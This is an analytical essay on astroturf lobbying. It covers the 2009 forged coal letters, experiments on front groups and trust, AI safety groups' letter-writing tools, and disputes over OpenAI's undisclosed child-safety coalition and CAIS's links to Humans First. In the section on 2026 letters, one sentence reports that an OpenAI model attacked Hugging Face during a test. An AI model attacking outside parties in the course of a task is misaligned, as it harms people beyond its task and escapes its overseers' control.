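The coal coalition also had time to act. On the morning of 25 June it told Hawthorn that Bonner should alert everyone promptly, but it set no deadline and did not check whether Bonner had done so. The coalition had its own lobbyists at the Capitol that week, and any of them could have told the three offices. Miller said relying on Bonner had been a mistake.

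The forged letters could not have defeated the bill on their own. Only one of the three recipients, Perriello, voted for it, and if he had voted no, it would still have passed by 218 to 213. Dahlkemper and Carney voted against it, but nobody has shown whether the letters influenced them. Offices were also getting a lot of other mail about the bill. Candice Miller, a Michigan Republican on the committee, said hers had received about 10,000 messages, roughly 70% of them against it.

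Perriello's office learned of the first forgery from Creciendo Juntos, a network to which Bonner & Associates had already confessed. Staff then noticed similar wording in other letters and found the five forged in the NAACP's name. Comparing the letters exposed these straight away, but staff had no reason to compare them until someone told them that one was fake. A call to the NAACP would also have exposed the five, since its national organisation supported much of the bill.

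### What the exposure cost

Bonner & Associates, which charged $750 a letter, lost its $43,500 fee, and the coalition said it would never hire the firm again. The firm referred the worker to the US Attorney's Office and took on a political scientist as an outside ethics adviser. It also promised to phone every organisation to confirm a letter before delivering it, an obvious precaution that it had not been taking.

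The coalition reprimanded three senior executives, including Miller, and imposed what he called "substantial financial penalties". It also put its main contract for this kind of work out to tender. New rules require authors to send their letters to officials themselves and the coalition to tell officials about any suspicious letter within 24 hours.

The lost fee was tiny compared with the rest of the campaign's spending. In *Statement of Chairman Edward J. Markey*, Markey (2009) says the coalition had paid Hawthorn nearly $3 million in the first half of 2009, and Bonner's contract was worth about 1.5% of that. The forgeries probably did more damage by giving the committee a reason to ask about the other 98.5%. Jay Inslee, a Democrat from Washington State, presented a Bonner training document that suggested asking people what they would cut from their budgets if their electricity bill doubled.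 Miller replied that the coalition had never said bills would double, and thought Bonner had come up with the line. Bonner said the talking points came from Hawthorn.

The people asking the questions were not neutral, since Edward Markey, who chaired the committee, was one of the bill's two authors. His staff concluded that a lack of oversight was the main cause of the fraud, and Markey asked why nobody had wondered how a new worker could get five letters in a day. The committee's senior Republican, James Sensenbrenner, also condemned the forgeries, but he blamed the temporary worker and thought the firm was right to fire him.

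Perriello's reaction was fairly mild. He said hardly anything in politics shocked him any more, though seeing the stolen letterheads had. He commended people from the coal coalition for tracking him down to apologise, and said some of its members had been constructive about the bill. He gave no sign of having become more hostile to the coal industry, but one legislator's public remarks are thin evidence, and he may have been angrier in private. The exposure did not save the bill either, and the Senate never voted on it.

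### Why a front group persuades

A front group is an organisation that looks independent but works for a sponsor. It is useful to the sponsor because people consider a speaker's interests when they judge a claim. When a coal company warns that a climate bill will raise electricity prices, listeners know that it wants to sell coal, but they take the same warning from a pensioners' club as information about how the bill would affect pensioners.

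If listeners then learn that the coal company was behind the club, they will discount the warning as they would have if they had known from the start. They will also have reason to doubt the company's other claims, because it was willing to deceive them. The company can therefore end up less trusted than if it had given the warning under its own name.

*The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment on campaigns that companies ran through front groups. While the sponsors stayed hidden, the campaigns made people's attitudes to the issue less favourable and improved their opinion of the front group. They didn't improve people's opinion of the corporate sponsors, since people didn't know the sponsors were involved. After the researchers exposed the campaigns, these effects faded and people thought worse of the sponsors.

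Front groups can also raise doubts about science. In an experiment on global warming, people who used astroturf groups' websites became less certain about its causes and the human role in it than people who used grassroots groups' websites. The two kinds of site differed in their arguments as well as their backers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from hiding the sponsor.

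In Pfau and colleagues' experiment, exposure could undo the gains because people could change their minds, but a legislator can't take back a vote. If a forged letter had persuaded Perriello to oppose the climate bill, the warning from Creciendo Juntos would have come too late, as the findings on the net neutrality comments did. So an organiser who cares about one vote and doesn't expect to need anyone's trust afterwards may not mind being exposed later.

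### Labels and exposures

Naming a sponsor at the start has a different effect from exposing one later. In *Building resilience to ExxonMobil’s disinformation through disclosures and inoculation*, Amazeen, Sovacool and colleagues (2025) showed some of their 1,045 American participants a misleading ExxonMobil advertisement, styled as news, that promoted the oil company's commitment to renewable energy. Some people saw it in a social media post labeled as an advertisement, and others saw it without the label. Some first read a warning from the head of the United Nations, and a control group saw neither the warning nor the advertisement.

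The label helped people recognise that they were looking at an advertisement. But in Boston University's *Native Ads Are Shaping Climate Opinions*, Michelle Amazeen says that most people still found it hard to tell such advertisements from real news, even with a label. Seeing the claims once also changed people's views, and those who had never seen the advertisement were the most likely to disagree with its claims. The warning helped people resist the advertisement. Pfau and colleagues also found that warning people in advance, which psychologists call inoculation, could protect them against front groups.

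This suggests that a message can still persuade people when it carries a label, which is mildly encouraging for honest organisers but less so for anyone who hopes disclosure rules will stop misleading campaigns. The two experiments also fit the idea that people punish the deception more than the sponsor. Pfau and colleagues expected a reaction against the sponsors if people learned that a campaign was intentionally misleading, whereas the ExxonMobil label only identified an advertisement. But the experiments used different messages and measured different things, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen if one campaign were tested both ways.

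### How much trust a campaign loses

Lock and Seele (2017) give the clearest numbers in *The Consequences of Astroturf Lobbying for Trust and Authenticity*. They based their experiment on a real campaign in Switzerland, where a 2013 referendum proposed banning golden handshakes and similar payments to executives. Economiesuisse, the main business lobby, spent eight million Swiss francs opposing the ban. A student job agency working for its public relations firm advertised for students to open fake email accounts, pose as "critical citizens" and argue against the ban under online articles. Economiesuisse denied any involvement, and the two agencies said they had acted on their own initiative.

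In December 2014 Lock and Seele invited 220 business students at a German university to read about a disguised version of this campaign, set in a fictional country. Some students, chosen at random, instead read about a pro-business student association that worked with the business lobby to argue the same case. The students then rated the organisation's honesty and reliability on a seven-point scale.

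The average rating for trust was 2.82 after the astroturf story and 3.58 after the other one. The gap of 0.76 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.35 to 1.17. To express it in terms of how much students differed from each other, divide it by the pooled standard deviation:

0.76 / √((0.89² + 0.99²) / 2) ≈ 0.8.

This is a large effect by the usual standards of psychology. If you picked one student at random from each group, the one who had read about the open campaign would be more trusting about 72% of the time. Students also rated the astroturf campaign as less authentic (3.30 against 3.74), but that difference just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.052).

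Both campaigns scored below 4, the middle of the scale. Openness reduced people's distrust of the business lobby, but they still did not trust it. The cause may partly explain this, since few people will sympathize with a campaign for executives' bonuses.

The sample was also small, with 82 valid answers after Lock and Seele removed people who had misunderstood the text or answered carelessly, although their introduction mentions 138 students. The astroturf story was based on a campaign that used fake accounts as well as a hidden sponsor. A group that recruits real supporters but doesn't disclose its funder has done something less serious and might lose less trust.

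Students who thought that such practices were common also trusted the organisation less, whichever story they had read. Lock and Seele see this as evidence that frequent astroturfing damages trust. But the distrust could easily have come first, since people who distrust organisations will tend to suspect them of cheating often. They also write that astroturfing "does not pay off" in the long run, but their experiment lasted about 20 minutes and did not measure whether the Swiss campaign had won any votes.

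### Suspicion of other groups

The organisations whose names Bonner's worker stole worried that people would stop believing them. Lisa Maatz of the AAUW, which does not campaign on energy, told the House Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming that the association's members visit Congress every week it is in session. They now feared that staff would doubt whether they were giving the association's real position. Hilary Shelton of the NAACP said that other organisations often ask for its advice, so a false letter could confuse them as well as the legislator.

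Perriello was more concerned about honest opponents of the climate bill. He said that when an office has to ask whether each call or letter is real, people on both sides who took the time to get in touch are done a disservice. His point applies most strongly to the coal coalition's own allies, because after the scandal a veterans' group that sincerely feared higher electricity costs would have looked more suspicious than one that supported the bill.

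In *Poisoning the Well*, Walker and Le tested whether exposing a hidden sponsor harms groups that had no part in the deception. They ran two survey experiments in which people learned that a local advocacy organisation was a front for a corporation or, in the second experiment, a think tank. Some participants read that the sponsor had a high reputation, some read that it had a low one, and others read nothing about its reputation. In both experiments, the exposure led to a statistically significant fall in trust in advocacy groups overall.

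*Poisoning the Well* attributes this to people judging a whole category by the member they have just heard about. That can be reasonable up to a point. Suppose a woman knows who is behind ten local groups, and one of them was a front. If she learns that an eleventh was also a front, the share of fronts among the groups she knows about rises from 10% to 18%, so she has reason to trust a twelfth a little less.

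People are likely to overreact when a hidden sponsor is exposed, because groups rarely make the news for being what they say they are. Someone who learns about groups mainly from scandals will think fronts are much more common than they are. Participants in an experiment have also just read about a front group, so it will be fresh in their minds when they answer the questions.

This harm gives organisers a weak incentive to be honest. Bonner & Associates lost a client but did not have to compensate the AAUW for any credibility the AAUW might have lost in other offices. An honest group can try to protect itself by making its letters easy to check, for example by naming someone who will confirm its position by phone. A named contact would have helped Perriello's staff only if they had thought to call.

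### Legislators, repeat campaigns and good causes

None of these experiments used legislators. Politicians might react less strongly than the public, because they are used to being lobbied and may already assume that somebody paid for the letters. Or they might react more strongly, because the deception was aimed at them and they will meet the same organisations again. Perriello's willingness to accept an apology fits the first possibility, but he had voted against the coal coalition's wishes anyway, so he had little to regret.

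The experiments also measured opinions soon after the exposure. Alloing and colleagues conclude from earlier research that trust suffers when people realise they have been deceived, but these experiments don't show how quickly it recovers. That matters a great deal to an organiser, because the scandal won't affect the next vote if people have forgotten it by then.

A group that returns to the same offices every year also runs the risk more often. If each hidden campaign had a 10% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one of ten would come to light would be

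1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or 65%.

The 10% figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. But the risk builds up over time, while the benefit of a hidden campaign may end with a single vote.

Most of the sponsors in these experiments were businesses, which people may already suspect of putting profit first. If a charity secretly paid for a campaign against child poverty, people might be more forgiving because they share its aims, or feel more betrayed because they had expected better of it. The closest test is the think tank in *Poisoning the Well*, and exposing it also reduced trust in other groups. But a think tank can be as partisan as any company, so it is a poor substitute for a charity that most people like.

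A hoax on the other side of the climate fight shows how concealment can hurt the organisers' own cause. In October 2009 the activist group the Yes Men hired a room at the National Press Club in the name of the US Chamber of Commerce and announced that the Chamber had changed its position on Waxman-Markey. According to Sensenbrenner, Reuters and The Washington Post were among the outlets that ran the story, and the Chamber sued. At the hearing on the coal letters, he used the hoax to argue that both sides deceived people, and contrasted the Yes Men with Bonner & Associates, which had at least fired somebody.

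## AI safety groups that openly ask supporters to write

Two of the main AI safety groups, ControlAI and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), advertise their letter campaigns on their own websites. ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. CAIS is an American non-profit best known for a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Even so, a legislator who opens one of the letters may not know where it came from, and a campaign counts as disclosed only if the group names itself to the recipient.

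### How the tools work

ControlAI's *How You Can Help* offers a three-step tool for contacting a representative by email, post or phone, and says it takes one to three minutes. British supporters enter their postcode, and the tool generates an email to their MP, according to *Write to your MP*. Americans can enter an address and have ControlAI generate a letter and send it to Congress by post, according to *Mail your Congress Members*.

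ControlAI says it will generate the message but doesn't say that the sender can change it. *Make your voice heard on AI Safety*, a guide to contacting German and EU politicians, calls the message "pre-written" and recommends it to people with only three minutes. Even if the tool allows editing, people with so little time are unlikely to add much, so most of the messages are probably form letters.

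ControlAI gives supporters outside Britain and the United States a template they can copy, edit freely and send on their own. The template, in *Write to your representative*, quotes the CAIS statement and asks the official to call for new laws on superintelligence. It ends with the sender's name and constituency and never mentions ControlAI. An official could still trace it by searching online for one of its sentences, as bloggers did with the letters praising President Bush.

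The British email probably reveals more, because ControlAI's *Take Action* says it asks an MP "about signing our campaign statement", and an MP would almost certainly find out whose statement it is before signing.

CAIS's tool, *Reach Your Officials About AI*, asks more of the sender, who chooses which offices to contact and ticks the issues that matter most to her. CAIS drafts an email based on her choices, invites her to preview and edit it, and then sends it on her behalf. CAIS does not promise to identify itself in the email.

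CAIS calls the message "personalized", but unless she edits it, only the choice of issues is hers. If there were six issues to choose from (an invented number), there would be

2⁶ − 1 = 63

possible selections, so 1,000 senders who edited nothing would produce a lot of duplicates. None of the 63 would tell an office how a bill would affect its district, which congressional staff say they want and rarely get.

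After a supporter sends the email, CAIS offers her a social media post to share, already written in the first person. It ends "honestly way easier than I expected, would recommend". The post names the tool, so it doesn't hide the organiser, but her friends will assume the words are her own.

The Future of Life Institute, another AI safety non-profit, lets senders change the message and forwards them any reply, according to its *Contact your Legislators*. If an office doesn't recognise the reply address, staff may work out that a group is involved, or they may suspect a fake. An unfamiliar reply address was one reason Gary Simrill phoned his friend in South Carolina.

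PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, gives people an editable email and urges them to explain why they care and to mention recent policy news. This takes more effort than pressing a button to send a form letter, so fewer people will finish, but an office can learn more from each email it gets.

None of these tools creates fake senders, and if an office phoned a sender, that person would probably confirm having written. The groups' funding is a separate question, and critics accuse some AI policy campaigners of hiding their backers.

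### What ControlAI counts

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), reported that between December 2024 and January 2026 the group's work led more than 30,000 people to send more than 160,000 messages to US and UK lawmakers, and won the support of more than 110 UK lawmakers for its campaign. A later, undated ControlAI page lists over 195,000 messages.

The first two figures work out to about five messages per person. An American who writes to both senators and her representative sends three messages at once, and she can use the tool again whenever ControlAI asks. The number of people is therefore a better measure of ControlAI's support than the number of messages. Congressional offices that count repeated messages from one person as a single contact will get a much lower total than ControlAI's.

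The messages were also spread thinly. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list had sent just over 10,000 emails by about May 2026, according to an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Unless British supporters also mailed many letters, roughly 150,000 of the 160,000 messages must have gone to the 535 members of Congress. That averages fewer than five a week per member over 14 months, very few for an office that gets 1,000 or more contacts a week.

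Only ControlAI can count the messages, and it has a reason to report a large number, since Miotti ends by inviting donors to get in touch. The number of lawmakers is easier to check because they support the campaign publicly. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in July that more than 125 UK lawmakers backed it, though that number may also have come from ControlAI.

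Of the 125 "UK lawmakers" who had signed by 5 May 2026, 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. The other 93 were split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, according to lgonza and the co-author. That makes about 46 MPs, or 7% of the 650.

They also signed a statement that is weaker than ControlAI's own position. They agreed that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and asked the government for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but not for a ban, which is ControlAI's main demand. Some signatories have since called for a ban, but a lawmaker could sign the statement and still oppose one.

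### Ten thousand emails and 160 meetings

ControlAI tells visitors to its website that lawmakers support the campaign "in part, because they have received thousands of messages from people like you". lgonza and the co-author think the messages played only a small part. They estimate that the 10,000 British emails directly produced about 5 to 10 supporters, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. By contrast, about 48.5% of the lawmakers ControlAI briefed who were not already supporters went on to sign.

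This assessment is not independent, because both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclose all of this, and they conclude that ControlAI's briefings deserve more funding. Some of the data came from ControlAI's staff, who would more easily remember who signed after a meeting than who signed because of an email.

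Ten thousand emails is about 15 for each MP. If every MP got some, the emails persuaded 0.8% to 1.5% of the MPs they reached, and briefing an MP was 30 to 60 times as likely to win their support as emailing them. The ratio is 500 to 1,000 if each email is counted separately, but that compares a single email with a whole lawmaker. There are other reasons to distrust even the smaller ratio.

The lawmakers who accepted a briefing had chosen to hear about AI. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes meetings of about 45 minutes, which an MP who thought the subject silly would probably have declined. The emails also reached MPs who thought that.

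The emails may also have helped the briefings succeed. García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with Parliament, reported that 1 in 3 lawmakers signed after a briefing in the campaign's first months, a share that rose to about 1 in 2 by 2026. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez says that growing numbers of constituents' emails "made the problem more salient", but also credits introductions from existing supporters, the spread of deepfakes and the speed of AI development. If an email made an MP more willing to take a meeting, or to sign after it, the forum assessment would count that MP as a success for briefings.

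Emails and briefings together don't account for all the supporters either. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings, which at a 48.5% success rate would have won about 78 of the 125 supporters. Emails produced 5 to 10 of the other 47. Many of the rest probably heard about the campaign from colleagues, as García Martínez says interest "spread from parliamentarian to parliamentarian".

This is especially likely in the House of Lords, whose members have no constituents. ControlAI's postcode tool sends emails to MPs, so it can't directly explain the support of about 46 peers. Some peers credit the group's staff. Lord Fairfax of Cameron thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare a speech on superintelligence, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a debate on an international moratorium by thanking the group for its support, according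 to a Parallel Parliament transcript (2026).

The emails look better when judged by the time they took. ControlAI says that an email takes less than a minute to send, so 10,000 emails took its supporters under 170 hours, or at most 17 to 33 hours for each lawmaker won over. About three advisers worked on the briefings for 16 months. If each worked 150 hours a month, that is 7,200 hours, or about 92 for each of the 78 lawmakers. This comparison favors the emails, because the advisers also had other duties, such as helping to draft an amendment on shutting down AI systems in an emergency, and the email figure leaves out the staff time needed to build the mailing list. It therefore doesn't show that emails are more efficient than briefings, but they may compare much better than the success rates suggest.

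An older British campaign relied much more heavily on letters. In 2005 the environmental group Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask to call for a climate law with binding targets. lgonza and a co-author report that about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs and that 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion in support, or one for every 485 people who wrote. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch. But signing such a motion commits an MP to little, and the campaign's coalition had grown to more than 100 organisations. Most politicians also already accepted that climate change was a problem, whereas extinction from AI was a much stranger subject when ControlAI began.

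ControlAI could test whether emails from constituents make MPs more likely to accept a briefing. It could pick 325 MPs at random, ask supporters in their constituencies to write, and then invite all 650 MPs. If 25% of the first group and 15% of the rest accepted, the difference would probably reflect a real effect, and an experiment of this size would have about a 90% chance of detecting an effect that large. The experiments on American legislators' votes needed a coalition willing to leave some legislators uncontacted, but ControlAI would only have to delay some of the emails for a few weeks.

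### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the US House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. AI safety groups feared that Congress would block the states and then pass nothing itself. The Senate's version, championed by Ted Cruz of Texas, would have denied broadband funding to states that kept regulating AI. Opponents had about six weeks to stop the measure.

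| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 May | 40 state attorneys general, from both parties, write to Congress against the ban |
| 22 May | The House passes the bill |
| 3 June | 260 state legislators, from all 50 states, write to Congress against the ban |
| Late June | Fight for the Future asks its supporters to phone their senators |
| 27 June | 17 Republican governors write to Congress against the ban |
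| 30 June | Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee abandons a compromise with Cruz |
| 1 July | The Senate removes the ban, 99–1 |

Fight for the Future, which had also rallied supporters of net neutrality in 2017, told people it needed "phones ringing off the hook". Other campaigners gathered petition signatures or circulated scripts with blanks for the caller's name and state. Some scripts asked senators to object that the ban had no place in a budget bill. Some campaigners also encouraged people to contact Senate Budget Committee members from other states, which was probably a waste of effort, since many offices set aside messages from people they don't represent.

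The campaigners got what they wanted, but the 99–1 vote greatly overstates how many senators anybody had to persuade. Removing the ban took a simple majority. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats and opposed the ban, so four Republicans were enough, and several had already criticised it in public. When Blackburn gave up on the compromise, the ban's supporters could see that they would lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The calls can't have converted 50 senators, but they may have swayed one or two whose votes mattered.

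Blackburn had good reasons to oppose the ban apart from the calls. Tennessee has a large music industry and had passed a law to protect performers from AI imitations of their voices. She said that Congress should not block state laws before it had passed its own protections for children and online privacy. Seventeen governors from her own party had also opposed the ban. The calls may have strengthened her doubts, but there is no evidence that they caused them.

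Counting the calls wouldn't show how much they contributed, because all the pressure on senators came in the same few weeks and favored the same outcome. There was no comparison group of similar senators who had heard from governors but not from constituents. It isn't even clear that the credit can be divided. If either the governors' letter or the phone calls would have been enough to make a senator drop the ban, removing just one of them would have made no difference. If she needed both, removing either would have kept her from dropping it, so each could be given full credit.

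### Writing to Congress in 2026

In 2026 much of the material for letters about AI came from the AI companies' own staff. In July more than 1,000 employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to prepare to slow AI development. A supporter posted an email for others to copy and warned them that the recipients' staff would probably just count each one. In September people at Anthropic, which makes Claude, said publicly that AI could end humanity. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency".

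Within days, the environmental group Food & Water Watch published a form letter supporting the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were about to introduce. The bill would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules. The group's name is at the top of the web page, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, but not in the message. The message misspells Anthropic as "Athropic" twice, so an office could find every unedited copy by searching for that spelling.

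Other letters began with individuals. Resistbot, a service that turns text messages into letters to officials, lets people add their names to a letter someone else has written. On 10 September a user named Courtney wrote to the Senate that she was "horrified to read today" about the warnings. At least 645 people signed, according to Resistbot's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*. Anyone who signed a week later sent a form letter that read like a personal reaction to that day's news, although nobody had set out to deceive the Senate.

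If each signature went to both of the signer's senators, 645 signatures would average about 13 letters per senator. That is more than the number of emails that seemed to sway New Hampshire's legislators, but a senator represents far more people and gets far more mail. A later letter, which also backed a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act, had 686 signatures (Resistbot's *Push for congressional regulation of AI*). Supporters of AI regulation also compete with other causes for callers. 5 Calls' *Demand Federal Regulation of AI* gives people a reason to phone Congress about AI, but the site had 52 issues in all, including food safety and bomb sales to Israel.

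Some legislators acted that September, though apparently not because of the letters. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about an incident in which one of its AI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Sanders planned a briefing for members of both parties. He was also already planning the bill when Food & Water Watch asked people to write in support of it, so the form letters could help it advance but did not prompt it. By late October the bill had been introduced in both chambers, and Resistbot's *No More Blank Checks for AI* called for members to cosponsor it before the session ended in January.

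Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reports that many Republicans dismissed the warnings as a "money grab" and distrusted the largest AI companies more than the technology. This is a problem for the letters, which rely heavily on statements from people at those companies. The Food & Water Watch letter quotes the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. A senator who thinks those executives exaggerate the danger to promote their products will discount the letter even if she knows the constituent is real and sincere.

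British politicians have raised the same objection with García Martínez, who replies that scientists with no product to sell give the same warning, and that some employees risked millions of dollars in shares to speak out. An adviser meeting a politician can give that reply when the objection comes up, but a supporter who sends a prewritten letter can't. If the tool allows edits, she could replace the executives' quotes with her own reasons for being worried.

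## Hidden and disputed backing in campaigns on AI policy

In 2026, AI companies and AI safety groups accused each other of faking public support. The accusers often mixed up what documents proved, what a group had not disclosed, and what they suspected about its motives. OpenAI paid for a child-safety coalition whose emails did not mention the company. The AI safety group CAIS helped start a populist movement and then faced a similar accusation, though the facts in its case are harder to judge.

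### OpenAI's child-safety coalition

At the end of 2025 California had two rival ballot measures on children and chatbots, one from OpenAI and one from Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families on technology. On 9 January Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the two organisations now supported a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would make AI companies estimate users' ages, stop advertising to children and undergo safety audits. OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote it, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* cites.

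OpenAI also set up a political committee, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form it filed with the state, lists the committee's full name, which includes "sponsored by OpenAI". Ann O'Leary, a lawyer at OpenAI, signed the form on 22 January.

LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that two technology policy groups warned legislators that the measure's definition of "severe harms" was too narrow and would shield AI companies from liability for damage to children's mental health. If voters approved the measure, changing it later would take a two-thirds vote of the legislature. In March, the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined child-safety advocates in asking OpenAI to withdraw it. Common Sense Media responded to the technology policy groups' criticism by saying the measure would be the strongest law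 of its kind in the country.

Child-safety groups therefore had good reason to care whether a request for their support came from OpenAI. In April the San Francisco Standard reported that some had not known it did. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026) summarises what the emails and the coalition's website showed. The table combines this with OpenAI's public announcement and its filing.

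| Date in 2026 | Document | Where OpenAI's name appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Joint press release | In the headline |
| 22 January | Filing with the state | In the committee's name |
| February | Emails to child-safety groups | In fine print on an attached flyer |
| March | Emails asking groups to endorse principles | Nowhere |
| 17 March | The coalition's new homepage and list of members | Nowhere |

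A journalist could find the sponsor in state records, but a small charity deciding whether to endorse a list of principles is unlikely to look there. The February emails could have discouraged people from checking, because they said the initiative was "sponsored by Common Sense".

The coalition's name was a clue, since it almost matches that of the ballot measure OpenAI had publicly supported. By March, though, the coalition was lobbying the legislature instead and asking groups to endorse "core policy principles for AI child safety", so someone who remembered the January news might not have connected the two. The change may also explain why the fine print disappeared, if the law required it only for material about a ballot measure.

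Two of the coalition's 14 listed member organisations resigned after learning of OpenAI's role. A third said it first heard of the connection when the Standard called. So at least 3 of the 14 apparently joined without knowing who was paying. The other 11 may have known and not minded, or found out later and decided to stay. One non-profit leader told the Standard that the discovery gave them "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails "pretty misleading".

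Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, found out about OpenAI's funding before joining and declined. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that Golin did not want OpenAI "to write their own rules" on how it deals with children. That objection was to OpenAI's role, so he could have refused even if he agreed with every principle on the list.

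The emails also named some state Assembly members' offices as collaborators, but those members told the Standard they had not spoken to the coalition about any bill. If that is true, the emails misled people about who supported the campaign as well as who paid for it.

OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's request for comment. Its best defence is that it had announced its support for the measure in January and put its name on the state filing, which suggests it was not trying to keep its involvement completely secret. But Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate political influence, reviewed the website and said it met the "classic definition of astroturfing".

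Some critics suspect that OpenAI supported age checks partly to increase sales at World, a company whose product can verify people's ages and which is chaired by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman's position at World is public knowledge, but it doesn't show that World's sales were the reason for the age checks, and Common Sense Media says it wrote the joint measure itself.

### Humans First

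Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* gives the fullest account of how Humans First began. Joe Allen, who had covered AI for Steve Bannon's right-wing show War Room, met two leaders of CAIS, Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, in 2025. Allen says they began discussing a new organisation that summer. In January 2026, Zhang and a CAIS colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated what became Humans First.

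CAIS staff asked others in AI safety who could lead its conservative half. Brendan Steinhauser, a former organiser in the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, suggested Amy Kremer, another Tea Party veteran. Kremer had helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Alexander McCoy, who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, led the liberal half.

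In March, about 75 people went to a Humans First meeting in a New York church. Half an hour after it started, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, shared an essay attacking the group and called it "a censorship power play", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. The post got more than 21 million views. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops AI, shared it and called the essay "troubling".

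In *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an essay in The Dossier, Jordan Schachtel argues that the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about the dangers of AI, built Humans First to win support for AI regulation from conservatives who would never have accepted it from Bay Area progressives. Schachtel says that Zhang and Agarwal did not publicise that they worked at CAIS, that the Humans First website did not name its founders, and that its Instagram account showed mostly staff from allied organisations.

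Humans First does have a link to CAIS. Jeremy Ornstein, an organiser at Humans First, told NBC News that CAIS had incubated the group and given it an initial loan, to be repaid from donations. In the summer, Kremer told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid the loan, but would not say how much it was. Humans First also did not tell Transformer whether it had other funders.

The link to effective altruist money is less direct. Coefficient Giving, a foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz finances, gave CAIS more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, and CAIS later lent an unknown sum to Humans First. (Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this.) The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) presents the link as more direct, saying that the group's early funding came from Open Philanthropy, the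 foundation's old name. A donation to CAIS in 2023 may have made the loan possible, but that would not mean Moskovitz chose to fund a conservative protest group.

Kremer responded that Moskovitz had not given money to CAIS for several years, and that Humans First was already separate from CAIS when she joined. The group may have been legally separate by then, but CAIS staff had helped search for someone to fill her position. CAIS denied that effective altruists had used it to seed the group, and wrote that "the less influence" effective altruists had on AI safety, the better.

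Allen, whom Schachtel portrays as a recruit, told NBC News, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged." He had summed up his views on AI as "Humans First" by May 2025, before the talks he says led to the organisation. Kremer said her conservative record spoke for itself and that she was not for sale.

These replies are convincing about Allen and Kremer, but they answer only part of the accusation, because a group with sincere leaders can still fail to tell the people it recruits who set it up. Schachtel makes the opposite mistake when he infers from the founders' jobs that the popular concern is artificial. In a 2025 Pew poll, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, so conservatives who worried about AI would have been easy to find.

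The group's later protests show how hard it can be to tell whether protesters support an organiser. More than 30 people demonstrated against a data centre in Kenilworth, New Jersey, on a day of protest that Humans First co-hosted. Almost none of those who spoke to Transformer knew much about Humans First except its name. They had come for their own reasons, so their opposition to the data centre wasn't manufactured. But Humans First would be misleading a senator if it said these people supported its plans for regulating AI models.

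The group's accusers have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Schachtel is a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, an advocacy group. Logan Dobson of Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, claimed, apparently falsely, that photographs showed AI-generated protesters. None of this affects Schachtel's point about who incorporated the group, which Transformer also reports.

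### What the accusation cost

A month after the meeting in the church, Humans First announced that it was becoming a purely conservative organisation with Kremer in charge. Its liberal half began to split off. Allen, who had wanted a nonpartisan movement, left. McCoy helped with the split and then left too.

According to Transformer, the astroturf charge seems to have played a significant part in this, since President Trump listened to several of the critics. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the left and right work differently and that the joint group "just wasn't going to work". Both explanations could be true. A group attacked as a progressive front might find it awkward to keep its progressives.

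The charge did not stop prominent conservatives from working with Humans First. In May, two months after Sacks's post, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed its letter asking the president to have the government examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release. Kremer was still meeting lawmakers on 22 July. Neither Transformer nor the Washington Examiner names a legislator who refused a meeting, withdrew support or changed a vote because of the group's origins.

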